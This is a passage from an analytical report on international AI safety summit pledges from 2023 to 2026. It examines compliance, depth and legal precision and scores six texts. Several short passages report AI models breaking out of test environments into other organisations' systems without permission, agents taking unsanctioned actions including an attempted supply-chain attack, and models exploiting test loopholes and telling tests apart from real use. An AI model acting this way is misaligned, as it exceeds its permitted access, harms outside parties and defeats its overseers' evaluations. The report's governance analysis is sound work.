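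As a legal example, Velasco and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they say built on the summit commitments. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, so the summits may have shaped the details of European regulation but did not start it.

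It is less clear how long the defenders should have to prove their case. The main objection to their argument is that they can never be proved wrong if they can always pick a longer timetable. In examples that Chayes and Chayes give, states went from a general agreement to specific limits in two years for ozone and six for air pollution, although in both cases the first agreement was already a treaty. Six years from Bletchley would give the defenders until November 2029. Women's suffrage, however, took 82 years to reach its tipping point.

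Finnemore and Sikkink cautioned that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that no theory yet predicts when one will. Abbott and Snidal expected hard and soft law to continue to coexist, because governments' reluctance to give up control offsets the advantages of binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that the two often work against each other, so a weak declaration may hinder a stricter rule instead of preparing for it. To make their claim testable, defenders of the summits would have to name the binding rule they expect and a date for it. Delay also does more harm with AI than with a slower problem, because a norm that took 20 years to spread would arrive many generations of models too late.

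The strongest defense of non-binding pledges is that no binding treaty was available. Dennis and colleagues wrote that more ambitious commitments "aren't currently politically feasible" and that demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away. The United States and Britain later refused to sign even the non-binding Paris statement, so a stricter treaty would have had little chance.

Governments did have one treaty available, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature between the Seoul and Paris summits. It could not have replaced an agreement on frontier AI, because it did not include China and left so much to each party's choice. But it shows that governments could negotiate a binding text on AI in those years. The defenders' reply also applies only to international law. Governments could still regulate companies at home without a treaty, as the EU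 did with the AI Act in 2024.

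## The case that pledges record what signers would have done anyway

Skeptics doubt that AI pledges have any effect, whether calming the public, as critics claim, or preparing the way for law, as defenders claim. Governments and companies choose which texts to sign and often help write them, so skeptics think they promise what already suits them. They then keep most of their promises but do little that they would not have done anyway. Chayes and Chayes expected high compliance for much the same reason. The skeptics accept that compliance is high but doubt that it is strong evidence that pledges change behavior.

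### Depth and compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated this argument with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% did any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same small number in each, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

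A treaty's depth is how far it requires signers to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from signers' conduct at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before.

Depth matters more than compliance. Suppose several AI companies would each test a new model for 2 weeks even without a pledge.

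| Promised testing | Signers who keep the promise | Average testing | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 100% | 2 weeks | None |
| 10 weeks | 50% | 6 weeks | 4 weeks more |

If companies would test for 2 weeks anyway, a pledge that requires no more than that has no effect, even if everyone keeps it. If they pledge 10 weeks and half of them still test for only 2, average testing rises from 2 weeks to 6. As long as signers who break a pledge behave as they would have without it, the average effect is the pledge's depth (the extra testing it requires) multiplied by the share of signers who keep it, here 8 weeks × 0.5 = 4 weeks. Even if only one company in ten kept the 10-week pledge, average testing would rise by 0.8 weeks.

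The example assumes that the same companies would sign both the easy pledge and the demanding one, but those least willing to test might refuse to sign the demanding one.

### Why deep agreements need enforcement

Downs and colleagues argued that even if deep agreements do more good, the temptation to cheat keeps states from making more of them. They modeled tariff cuts as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two countries is better off if both cut tariffs, but better off still if only the other does. As the agreed cut grows, both countries gain more from cooperating, but the gain from cheating grows faster.

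In this model, only the threat of retaliatory tariffs stops a country from cheating. With the values that Downs and colleagues chose, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to protect a 5% tariff cut. Even a threat to retaliate forever can protect a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

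AI developers face a similar but harder problem. Two companies might both prefer that each test for 10 weeks, even though each would gain customers by releasing first. But if one cheated and the other punished it by cutting its own testing, that would add to the danger. Somebody else, such as a government or a large customer, would have to impose the penalty, and the summit texts don't assign that job to anyone.

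For evidence, Downs and colleagues looked at arms control, the environment and trade. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The Montreal Protocol is one of the best-known successes in environmental law, but most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified it. According to research cited by Downs and colleagues, it mainly "codified reductions" that polluters were already prepared to make. In trade, by contrast, states agreed to steadily deeper cuts in trade barriers, and they also made it easier to punish violators when they created the World Trade Organization.

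The paper also reinterprets two cases that defenders of soft law often cite. Tanker owners installed the separate ballast tanks that Chayes and Chayes wrote about, but ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The ecologists who persuaded governments to agree on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean got one with no meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

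Some agreements do not fit this argument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons in Europe with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that deep arms cuts in this period reflected the collapse of the Soviet system more than the treaties, but the two sides signed this treaty four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Montreal Protocol also became much deeper from 1990, when its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals, so an agreement can start shallow and deepen, as the defenders hope. Downs and colleagues saw nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, but they objected to treating good compliance with them as evidence that deep agreements can also do without enforcement.

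### Do treaties screen or constrain?

Political scientists have tested the skeptics' suspicion on a promise to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international business, such as imports, and they cannot formally take the promise back. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to have such restrictions than countries that had not. Simmons's explanation was that signing puts a government's reputation with investors at stake.

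Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same records, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to examine what happened before each signature. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about four years before signing. When she accounted for other influences, countries in those four years already behaved like signatories. One reason is that the IMF first pressed governments to lift their restrictions and usually urged them to sign only afterward.

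A selection effect is a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing and that researchers can mistake for an effect of signing. Von Stein used a statistical model designed to allow for selection, including unmeasured causes such as a government's belief in open markets. By this estimate, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the treaty's apparent effect. The commitment made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

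Von Stein concluded that the treaty mainly screens out governments with no intention of complying, because becoming eligible to sign takes so much effort that they do not try. Investors can therefore learn something about a government from its signature, even if signing does not constrain it.

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its signers and constrain them. If breaking a treaty hurts a government, governments that expect to break it will not sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. They added that governments may improve their conduct before signing because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the early change.

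Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's numbers. When they kept von Stein's other modeling choices the same, allowing for selection lowered the estimated effect of signing only from 16 points to 13 for countries a year past their last restriction. Most of the drop from 27 points came from other changes to the model, such as how it handled the passage of time. They then compared signers with similar non-signers, matching them on past restrictions and on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. Signers were 17.7 points less likely to have restrictions in the year of signing, although the margin of error just included zero, and 24.2 points less likely the year after.

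This does not settle the dispute. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledged that their method cannot rule out unmeasured causes. They also found close matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 signers, and most of the matched signers in the sample they describe still had restrictions shortly before signing. The two studies may therefore cover partly different groups of countries. Both found at least a short-lived effect, so the evidence does not support the claim that signing never matters. But it does show that much of the gap between signers and non-signers can exist before anyone signs.

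### What AI signers gave up

By the skeptics' reasoning, the AI promises to watch are those that go against the signer's interests. Several of the 2023 White House promises do not. OpenAI had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such tests. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their model weights from thieves, and they were already looking for uses of AI in medicine. Marking AI-made images could hurt a company more, because some users will prefer a product that leaves no mark.

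In Seoul, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks stay too high, which is the most demanding of the pledges as written. A company that kept this promise could lose months of sales and its place among the leaders. But each company sets its own risk threshold, so it can also decide how much it is likely to lose.

The same promise can require much more of one signer than of another. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before Seoul, so promising to have one required little of them, while a company without one had to write it. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit. The date alone cannot show whether this was existing practice, as a skeptic would say, or whether the approaching summit gave the company a reason to finish, as Simmons and Hopkins's point about early compliance suggests.

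The Joint Commitment of September 2026 raises the same question. Duball reported that President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" developers were already doing, and a skeptic would say much the same, that the agreement records existing practice. Some signers had also considered independent audits before. Two weeks earlier, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July. Still, talking about outside tests commits a company to much less than submitting to them, so the audits could be a real change if the auditors are free to report bad news.

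The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The signers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). They agreed to ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Few companies would describe their current approach differently, so outsiders cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a signer has changed what it does.

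AI pledges also do little to screen signers. The IMF wanted countries to change before they signed, whereas AI companies sign and promise to act later. Signing therefore requires little in advance and is weak evidence that a company is careful. A government could reverse the order by admitting a company only after outsiders had tested its models. The list of signers would probably be shorter, but Downs and colleagues thought a small group of willing members might agree to more than a large one.

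A high score for keeping promises is therefore hard to interpret. A company can earn one by changing its conduct or by promising only what it already does, and a company with a lower score may have attempted more. Comparing scores under a single pledge does not solve the problem, because some signers were already doing more of what it asks than others.

### When a promise to carry on still matters

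A pledge that merely records existing practice can still have an effect if it stops later backsliding. Its depth depends on what signers would have done later without it, which may differ from what they were doing when they signed. Suppose a company tests each model for 2 weeks and pledges to continue. If competition would have cut testing to 1 week within a year, keeping the pledge preserves a week of testing that would have been lost, even though nothing seems to change.

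The IMF research offers some support for this. By the lowest estimate Simmons and Hopkins discussed, a country that had lifted its restrictions a year earlier had a 24% chance of bringing them back if it had not signed, and an 11% chance if it had. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that the commitment had less influence on policy after a country's government moved from right to left, but still had some. A new government may not share the beliefs that led an earlier one to sign, so those beliefs alone cannot easily explain why it complies.

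Pressure to backslide is easy to imagine in AI. Duball cites a New York Times report on emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models. According to the same report, the company also ignored staff concerns about security months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

But AI pledges are less suited to preventing backsliding than the IMF treaty. The treaty is binding, the IMF consults its members every year, and investors notice when a government restricts payments. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can rewrite its safety framework without anyone else's approval. A modest pledge can also lead a company to test less than it otherwise would, for example if it would have increased its testing to 5 weeks but instead treats the promised 2 as good enough.

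Outsiders can only catch backsliding if they have an exact record of where a company started. If a company has promised two weeks of testing by people outside the team that built the model, anyone with access to the dates can see when it cuts the testing to one week. Wording like the Paris Call's "where appropriate" doesn't allow this check.

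## How much the texts oblige anyone to do

People who disagree about whether signers kept an AI pledge often disagree about what it required. Some of the summit texts contain hardly any promises, so there is little in them for signers to break.

### Three scales

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed rating international agreements on obligation, precision and delegation, rather than just sorting them into law and non-law.

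Obligation is the degree to which a text binds its signers. It is high when states accept an unconditional duty in language showing that they mean it as law, and moderate in treaties with escape clauses. It is low in recommendations and in texts whose signers deny that they are making law. In 1975, for example, the Western and Soviet blocs signed the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights, but specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

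Precision is how exactly a text defines what its signers should do. A speed limit is more precise than a ban on reckless driving, which leaves whoever judges the driver to decide what counts as reckless. When a text is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a signer has complied.

Delegation is how much authority signers give a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It is high when a court's decisions bind the signers, moderate when a mediator or monitoring body can only advise or publish, and low when signers bargain among themselves.

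An agreement can rate high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but vague, and no outside body could rule on disputes without the parties' consent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added exact limits, and Abbott and colleagues rated it higher on precision than the convention but still low on delegation. They placed the G7, a club of governments that issues joint statements, near the bottom of all three scales. They defined the scales by an agreement's rules and procedures rather than its effects, so an agreement can rate high on all three and still achieve little.

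### Scoring six AI texts

By these standards, all six AI texts below are low on obligation, because none is legally binding. Telling them apart requires finer distinctions at the low end of the scale.

| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signers only describe a situation | Nobody could tell whether a signer had complied | Only the signers have a role |
| 1 | Signers state shared aims or encourage others | Signers name actions but decide for themselves what counts | Signers report publicly on themselves |
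| 2 | Signers commit to particular conduct, without legal force | An outsider could identify at least one definite failure | Outsiders examine conduct but cannot compel a change |
| 3 | Signers are legally bound | Exact amounts, dates or methods leave little to interpret | A court or agency can make binding decisions |

Each text gets the score of its strongest clause on each scale, which favors texts that mix firm and weak wording. The scores come from this report's own coding of the texts.

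| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "collaborating as appropriate" |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | "commit not to develop or deploy" |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "we note the voluntary commitments" |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "voluntary" |
| White House Joint Commitment, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | "each of our companies are committed to doing this" |
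| Paris Call, 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2 | "under the oversight of those authorities" |

The three declarations that only governments signed get the same scores. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A government that did nothing afterward could say it had collaborated as far as was appropriate.

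The signers of the 2025 Paris statement listed priorities, such as wider access to AI and less harm to the environment. They also noted the company commitments from Seoul, so Transformer's complaint that the summit ignored them entirely is slightly too strong, but noting them requires nothing of anyone. The New Delhi declaration is no firmer, since it uses "voluntary" 15 times and includes no means of tracking what signers do.

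The other three texts do contain commitments, and companies made most of them.

### One clause from Seoul

The strictest promise in the six documents is in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's text, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

The promise covers only the signing companies' frontier models, which they define as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model can therefore drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. A company that trails the leaders by a year may never have a model that the promise covers.

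Refusing to develop or deploy a model is the last of several steps. First, the company describes what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold. It must set procedures that let work continue only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. It has to refuse to develop or deploy the model only "in the extreme", when safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep the risk low enough. The signers did not specify whether "cannot" also covers safeguards that exist but would cost too much.

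The promise not to develop such a model is harder to keep than the promise not to deploy it, because a company has to find out that the model is too dangerous before it finishes building it. Yet the signers agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate".

The text sets one deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. The promise to hold back a dangerous model has no date because it applies whenever a model reaches a threshold. But the signers agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them. A company whose model is close to a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and go ahead with the model.

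The company also sets the threshold itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses the risk itself. The signers promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in these assessments, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders take part. They also wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not say who would do this.

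Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model could. The company adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions, judges that the risk is now below the threshold and releases the model. A week later, outside researchers get past the filter. The company judged badly, but it did not break its promise not to deploy the model, because the promise depended on the company's own assessment. It would have broken the promise if it had released the model after its own staff found the risk still too high, but only employees could see the evidence of that.

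In the Seoul text, the companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. This commitment may matter more in the long run, because if governments ever agreed on shared thresholds, the companies would already have accepted that their own should match. Defenders of the summits hope for this kind of link between soft and hard law.

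### Auditors and authorities

Accounts of the two-page White House Joint Commitment differ on whether companies "must" or "should" set up its four layers of controls. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) uses "must", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) uses "should". The commitment scores 2 for obligation under either wording, because the signers also declared themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

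The companies agreed to use internal controls to ensure that their models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways. This is a promise about results, made in response to real failures, and the owner of a hacked system could notice when a company broke it. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On this point, at least, the signers promised more than they had managed before, which counts against the skeptics' view that pledges only record existing practice.

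The accord's promise of an outside audit is weaker than it sounds. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so an auditor could correctly report that a weak control works as designed. The findings go to an independent committee of the company's board. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so the audits cover how well a company follows its procedures more than how dangerous its models are.

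President Trump signed the accord too, but neither account mentions anything the government agreed to do. The signers acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The verbs in the Paris Call show where its signers were willing to make promises. In the part of the Dutch government's text that sets out what they will do, they "commit" or are "committed" nine times. Five times they only recognize or acknowledge something, including on several of the most disputed subjects. Governments recognize the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, a problem mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. No signer promises specific action on either problem.

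Some of the firmer promises are also imprecise. Developers do not specify to whom or by when they will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Their shutdown mechanisms cover only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies that other people run. The examples of such mechanisms include restrictions and pauses, so a company might claim to comply without being able to turn a model off completely. These gaps explain the score of 1 for precision.

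The Paris Call does better on delegation. Its signers commit to follow safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. But a few lines later, developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". Under the coding rule, the score is based on the stronger commitment, although a company's lawyers would probably cite the "where appropriate" wording.

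Governments' own promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is fairly concrete, because an employee could find out whether a government has set one up. Nothing governments promised at Bletchley is as easy to check.

### A binding treaty with broad duties

A treaty can be legally binding and still require little of states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI gets a 3 for obligation, because a state that ratifies it accepts duties under international law. Its precision is closer to 1, because each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but largely chooses those measures itself. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but does not have to impose one.

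The convention's exemptions matter most for frontier AI. National defense is outside its scope, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries AI safety researchers happens at this stage, when a company is training a model or using it only internally. The Paris Call's shutdown promise is nonbinding, but it covers both training and internal use, which the treaty generally does not.

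A party can either apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies or deal with the risks they pose through other suitable measures. It must declare which it has chosen.

Supervision under the convention is light. Each party reports on its progress to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on, and the convention does not create a court. It scores 1 for delegation, or 2 if one counts the independent oversight bodies that each party must have at home.

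Canada and Japan signed the convention in February 2025, but by the middle of that year it had none of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty generally has to avoid defeating its purpose, but the treaty's other duties do not yet bind that state.

Abbott and colleagues described agreements of this type 25 years earlier. Their examples of high obligation with low precision and delegation included the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and a Council of Europe treaty on national minorities. The ozone case suggests that such a treaty can be a useful start if a stricter protocol follows. The parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention could likewise negotiate a protocol on frontier models, though it would bind only the states that ratified it.

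### Did the wording become firmer?

Precision rose from Bletchley in 2023 to Seoul, fell back to the lowest score in the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, and recovered in the autumn of 2026. No later text in the table exceeds Seoul's score. Seoul is also the only one of the six texts in which companies promise to set thresholds and to give up a model that crosses them. These results count against the view of the summits' defenders, who expect the texts to become more precise.

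Delegation fits the defenders' prediction better. In 2024 companies only had to explain whether outsiders were involved in evaluating their models. By late 2026 they had promised outside audits in one text and oversight by national authorities in another. Governments' promises also became firmer between Bletchley and the Paris Call.

The broad declarations require almost nothing, as critics say. The company texts require more, since a company that missed the Seoul deadline or had no auditor would clearly have failed to do what it promised.

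Fewer governments have usually signed texts with firmer wording, as Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law would predict. The two declarations that both the United States and China signed have some of the lowest scores, while neither country signed the Paris Call. Seoul is a partial exception, since American companies and the Chinese company Zhipu accepted the same fairly precise text there.

### What the scores leave out

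Researchers usually have two people code each text separately and report how often they agree. Only one person coded the table above, so it lacks this check, and some of its scores could easily change. If a 2 for precision required a date in the signed text, the Joint Commitment would drop to 1, because the White House set its deadlines only later. Scoring the typical clause instead of the strongest would lower the Paris Call most, because it mixes firm and weak sentences so much.

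Studies that code AI texts have mostly recorded which subjects the texts cover rather than how far they bind anyone. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) coded 84 documents for the principles they contained. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed widely on what these meant and how to put them into practice, so two texts can name the same principle and require different things.

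AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, includes a copy of the UK government's Seoul text with labels for its subject and legal status. It lists the commitments as proposed by a private company and "not yet enacted". The "not yet enacted" category was designed for bills and fits badly here, because 16 companies have already agreed to the commitments. A second editor had not yet reviewed the subject labels.

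Even if everyone who coded a text agreed perfectly, their ratings would not show its depth, meaning how much it requires parties to change their behavior. The SALT II arms agreement set exact limits that required little change. The Seoul deadline was also exact, but it required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety frameworks.

The scores also don't measure what signers write afterward. After Seoul, one company might publish a measurable threshold in its safety framework and another might publish a paragraph about acting responsibly, but both would have signed the same text, which scores 2 for precision.

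## What governments did after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Governments have kept most of their summit promises to create bodies and publish reports, although some of this work was under way before they promised it. They have made much less progress on agreeing when an AI model is too dangerous to develop or release.

| Promise | Summit | Result by December 2026 | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
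| A scientific report on frontier AI | Bletchley, November 2023 | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | No |
| Public bodies able to test AI models | Bletchley | Institutes in Britain, the US and several other countries | Yes in Britain, which already had a taskforce |
| Testing with companies before release | Bletchley | Voluntary testing of some companies' models | Partly; three companies had agreed to give access by June 2023 |
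| A network of safety institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | Still meets, under a new name | Partly; Britain had agreements with the US and Singapore |
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds | Seoul | No shared thresholds | No |
| A coalition on AI and the environment | Paris, February 2025 | 91 partners at launch | The coalition was new |
| A fund for AI in the public interest | Paris | $400 million committed at launch | The fund was new |
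| Wider access to AI resources | New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation with no means of tracking it | Unclear, because signers set no starting point |

### The scientific report

At Bletchley, countries backed a single scientific report that was meant to be "international, independent and inclusive", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version days before the Seoul summit and a full report shortly before the Paris one. A second full report followed in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

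The second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a process that fits the original promise fairly well. The writers had full control over the text, and more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel. The list includes China and India but not the United States, although many contributors work at American universities. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute help run the project, so it still depends partly on the government that launched it.

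The report makes no policy recommendations, and governments never promised to act on its findings. Publishing it did not produce the shared understanding governments wanted, at least not at first. RUSI reported that only weeks after the first full report appeared, the opening speaker at the Paris summit told delegates they could dismiss the risk that AI could destroy humanity as science fiction.

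Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models exploit loopholes in the tests and more often distinguish a test from real use. This has happened while governments have been building up their testing bodies.

### The safety institutes and their network

Britain had a testing team before it hosted the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building the team, would become the new institute and keep its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisory board. The taskforce had started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent, promised to invest in safe AI development for the rest of the decade and gave the institute priority access to a new supercomputer.

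The American institute did not come out of the Bletchley talks either. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in a speech in London on the summit's first day. The timing and location suggest that the summit may still have given Washington a reason to hurry. Congress later allowed the institute up to $10 million for its first year.

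The summits probably had more influence on the countries that came next. By May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits Bletchley with establishing the idea of a safety institute and Seoul with spreading it. These governments might have set up testing bodies anyway as models improved, but probably not so many in six months.

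Ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work on AI safety science in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The resulting network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute, AISI, lists among its publications a joint international test of AI agents from July 2025, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. Its members have worked on measuring what models can do but have not agreed on what level of capability is unacceptable.

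The word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the network and its two best-known members. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, and said it would focus on security risks, not bias. At its launch, the institute's remit had included "social harms like bias and misinformation". The change in practice was smaller than the one announced. The institute has since published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI affects productivity at work.

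The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI focuses on national security risks and also assesses foreign models. The two countries' bodies still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

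Testing dangerous models has also caused problems. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's routine cybersecurity tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident, studied why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and tightened security around its tests.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

According to the UK government, Sunak closed the summit on 2 November 2023 by announcing a "historic agreement" for governments and AI companies to test models together before and after release. Perrigo reported that Sunak said the companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models.

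The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the published text of the session, says that ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and everyone present shared an "ambition" to put the outcome into practice. The text does not commit any company to handing over a model. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* pointed out that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

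The text also limited what Britain could expect. In it, governments recognized their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed "within their countries". Read literally, that wording left the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mainly to the United States, although the text encouraged governments to collaborate.

Sunak had already announced some of this access in June 2023, when he told London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed. Sunak also did not specify whether testers would receive a model's weights or only send it questions through an interface. With the weights, testers can alter a model and examine it more closely, whereas through an interface they may see only what the company's filters let through.

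In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the British institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported in its summary of the findings that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

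These companies fell short of what Sunak had told the public, but they did not break the published agreement, which did not promise access. In statements issued with the institute's launch, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI welcomed it and mentioned no limits on access. If Politico was right, the announcement was close to governance theater in its first months, because it gave an impression of control that did not match how most of the leading developers behaved. But by February 2024 the institute had begun testing some models before release, which is consistent with Politico's account of Google DeepMind. The institute doesn't publicize every test, so outsiders may underestimate its access.

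### What access Britain has now

Access improved later in 2024. The British and American institutes, which had agreed in April to test models jointly, published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Progress was uneven, and Google faced a dispute in 2025 over its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 that year, and in 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and then received a newer version. AISI has also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

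In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one took just over five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The conditions favored the models, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

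For this test, OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. This was better access than Sunak's announcement specified. With the safeguards on, a refusal might have shown only that they worked, and AISI could have learned much less about what the model could do if someone got past them.

Yet AISI had no say over the release. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it a few days later. AISI published its results on 1 December, concluding that they supported OpenAI's decision to give the model its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. The public therefore got an independent check on the company's assessment, but about two weeks after the release.

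Companies still give access by choice. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and no British law requires a developer to submit a model. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI also took part in the Bletchley session, but there is no similar partnership with any of them in AISI's list of publications.

The voluntary arrangement outlasted a binding American rule. Three days before Sunak's announcement, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the government when training potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Defenders of soft law can fairly point out that legal duties don't always last longer than voluntary commitments, though an act of Congress would have been harder to undo than an executive order.

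### The plan for shared thresholds

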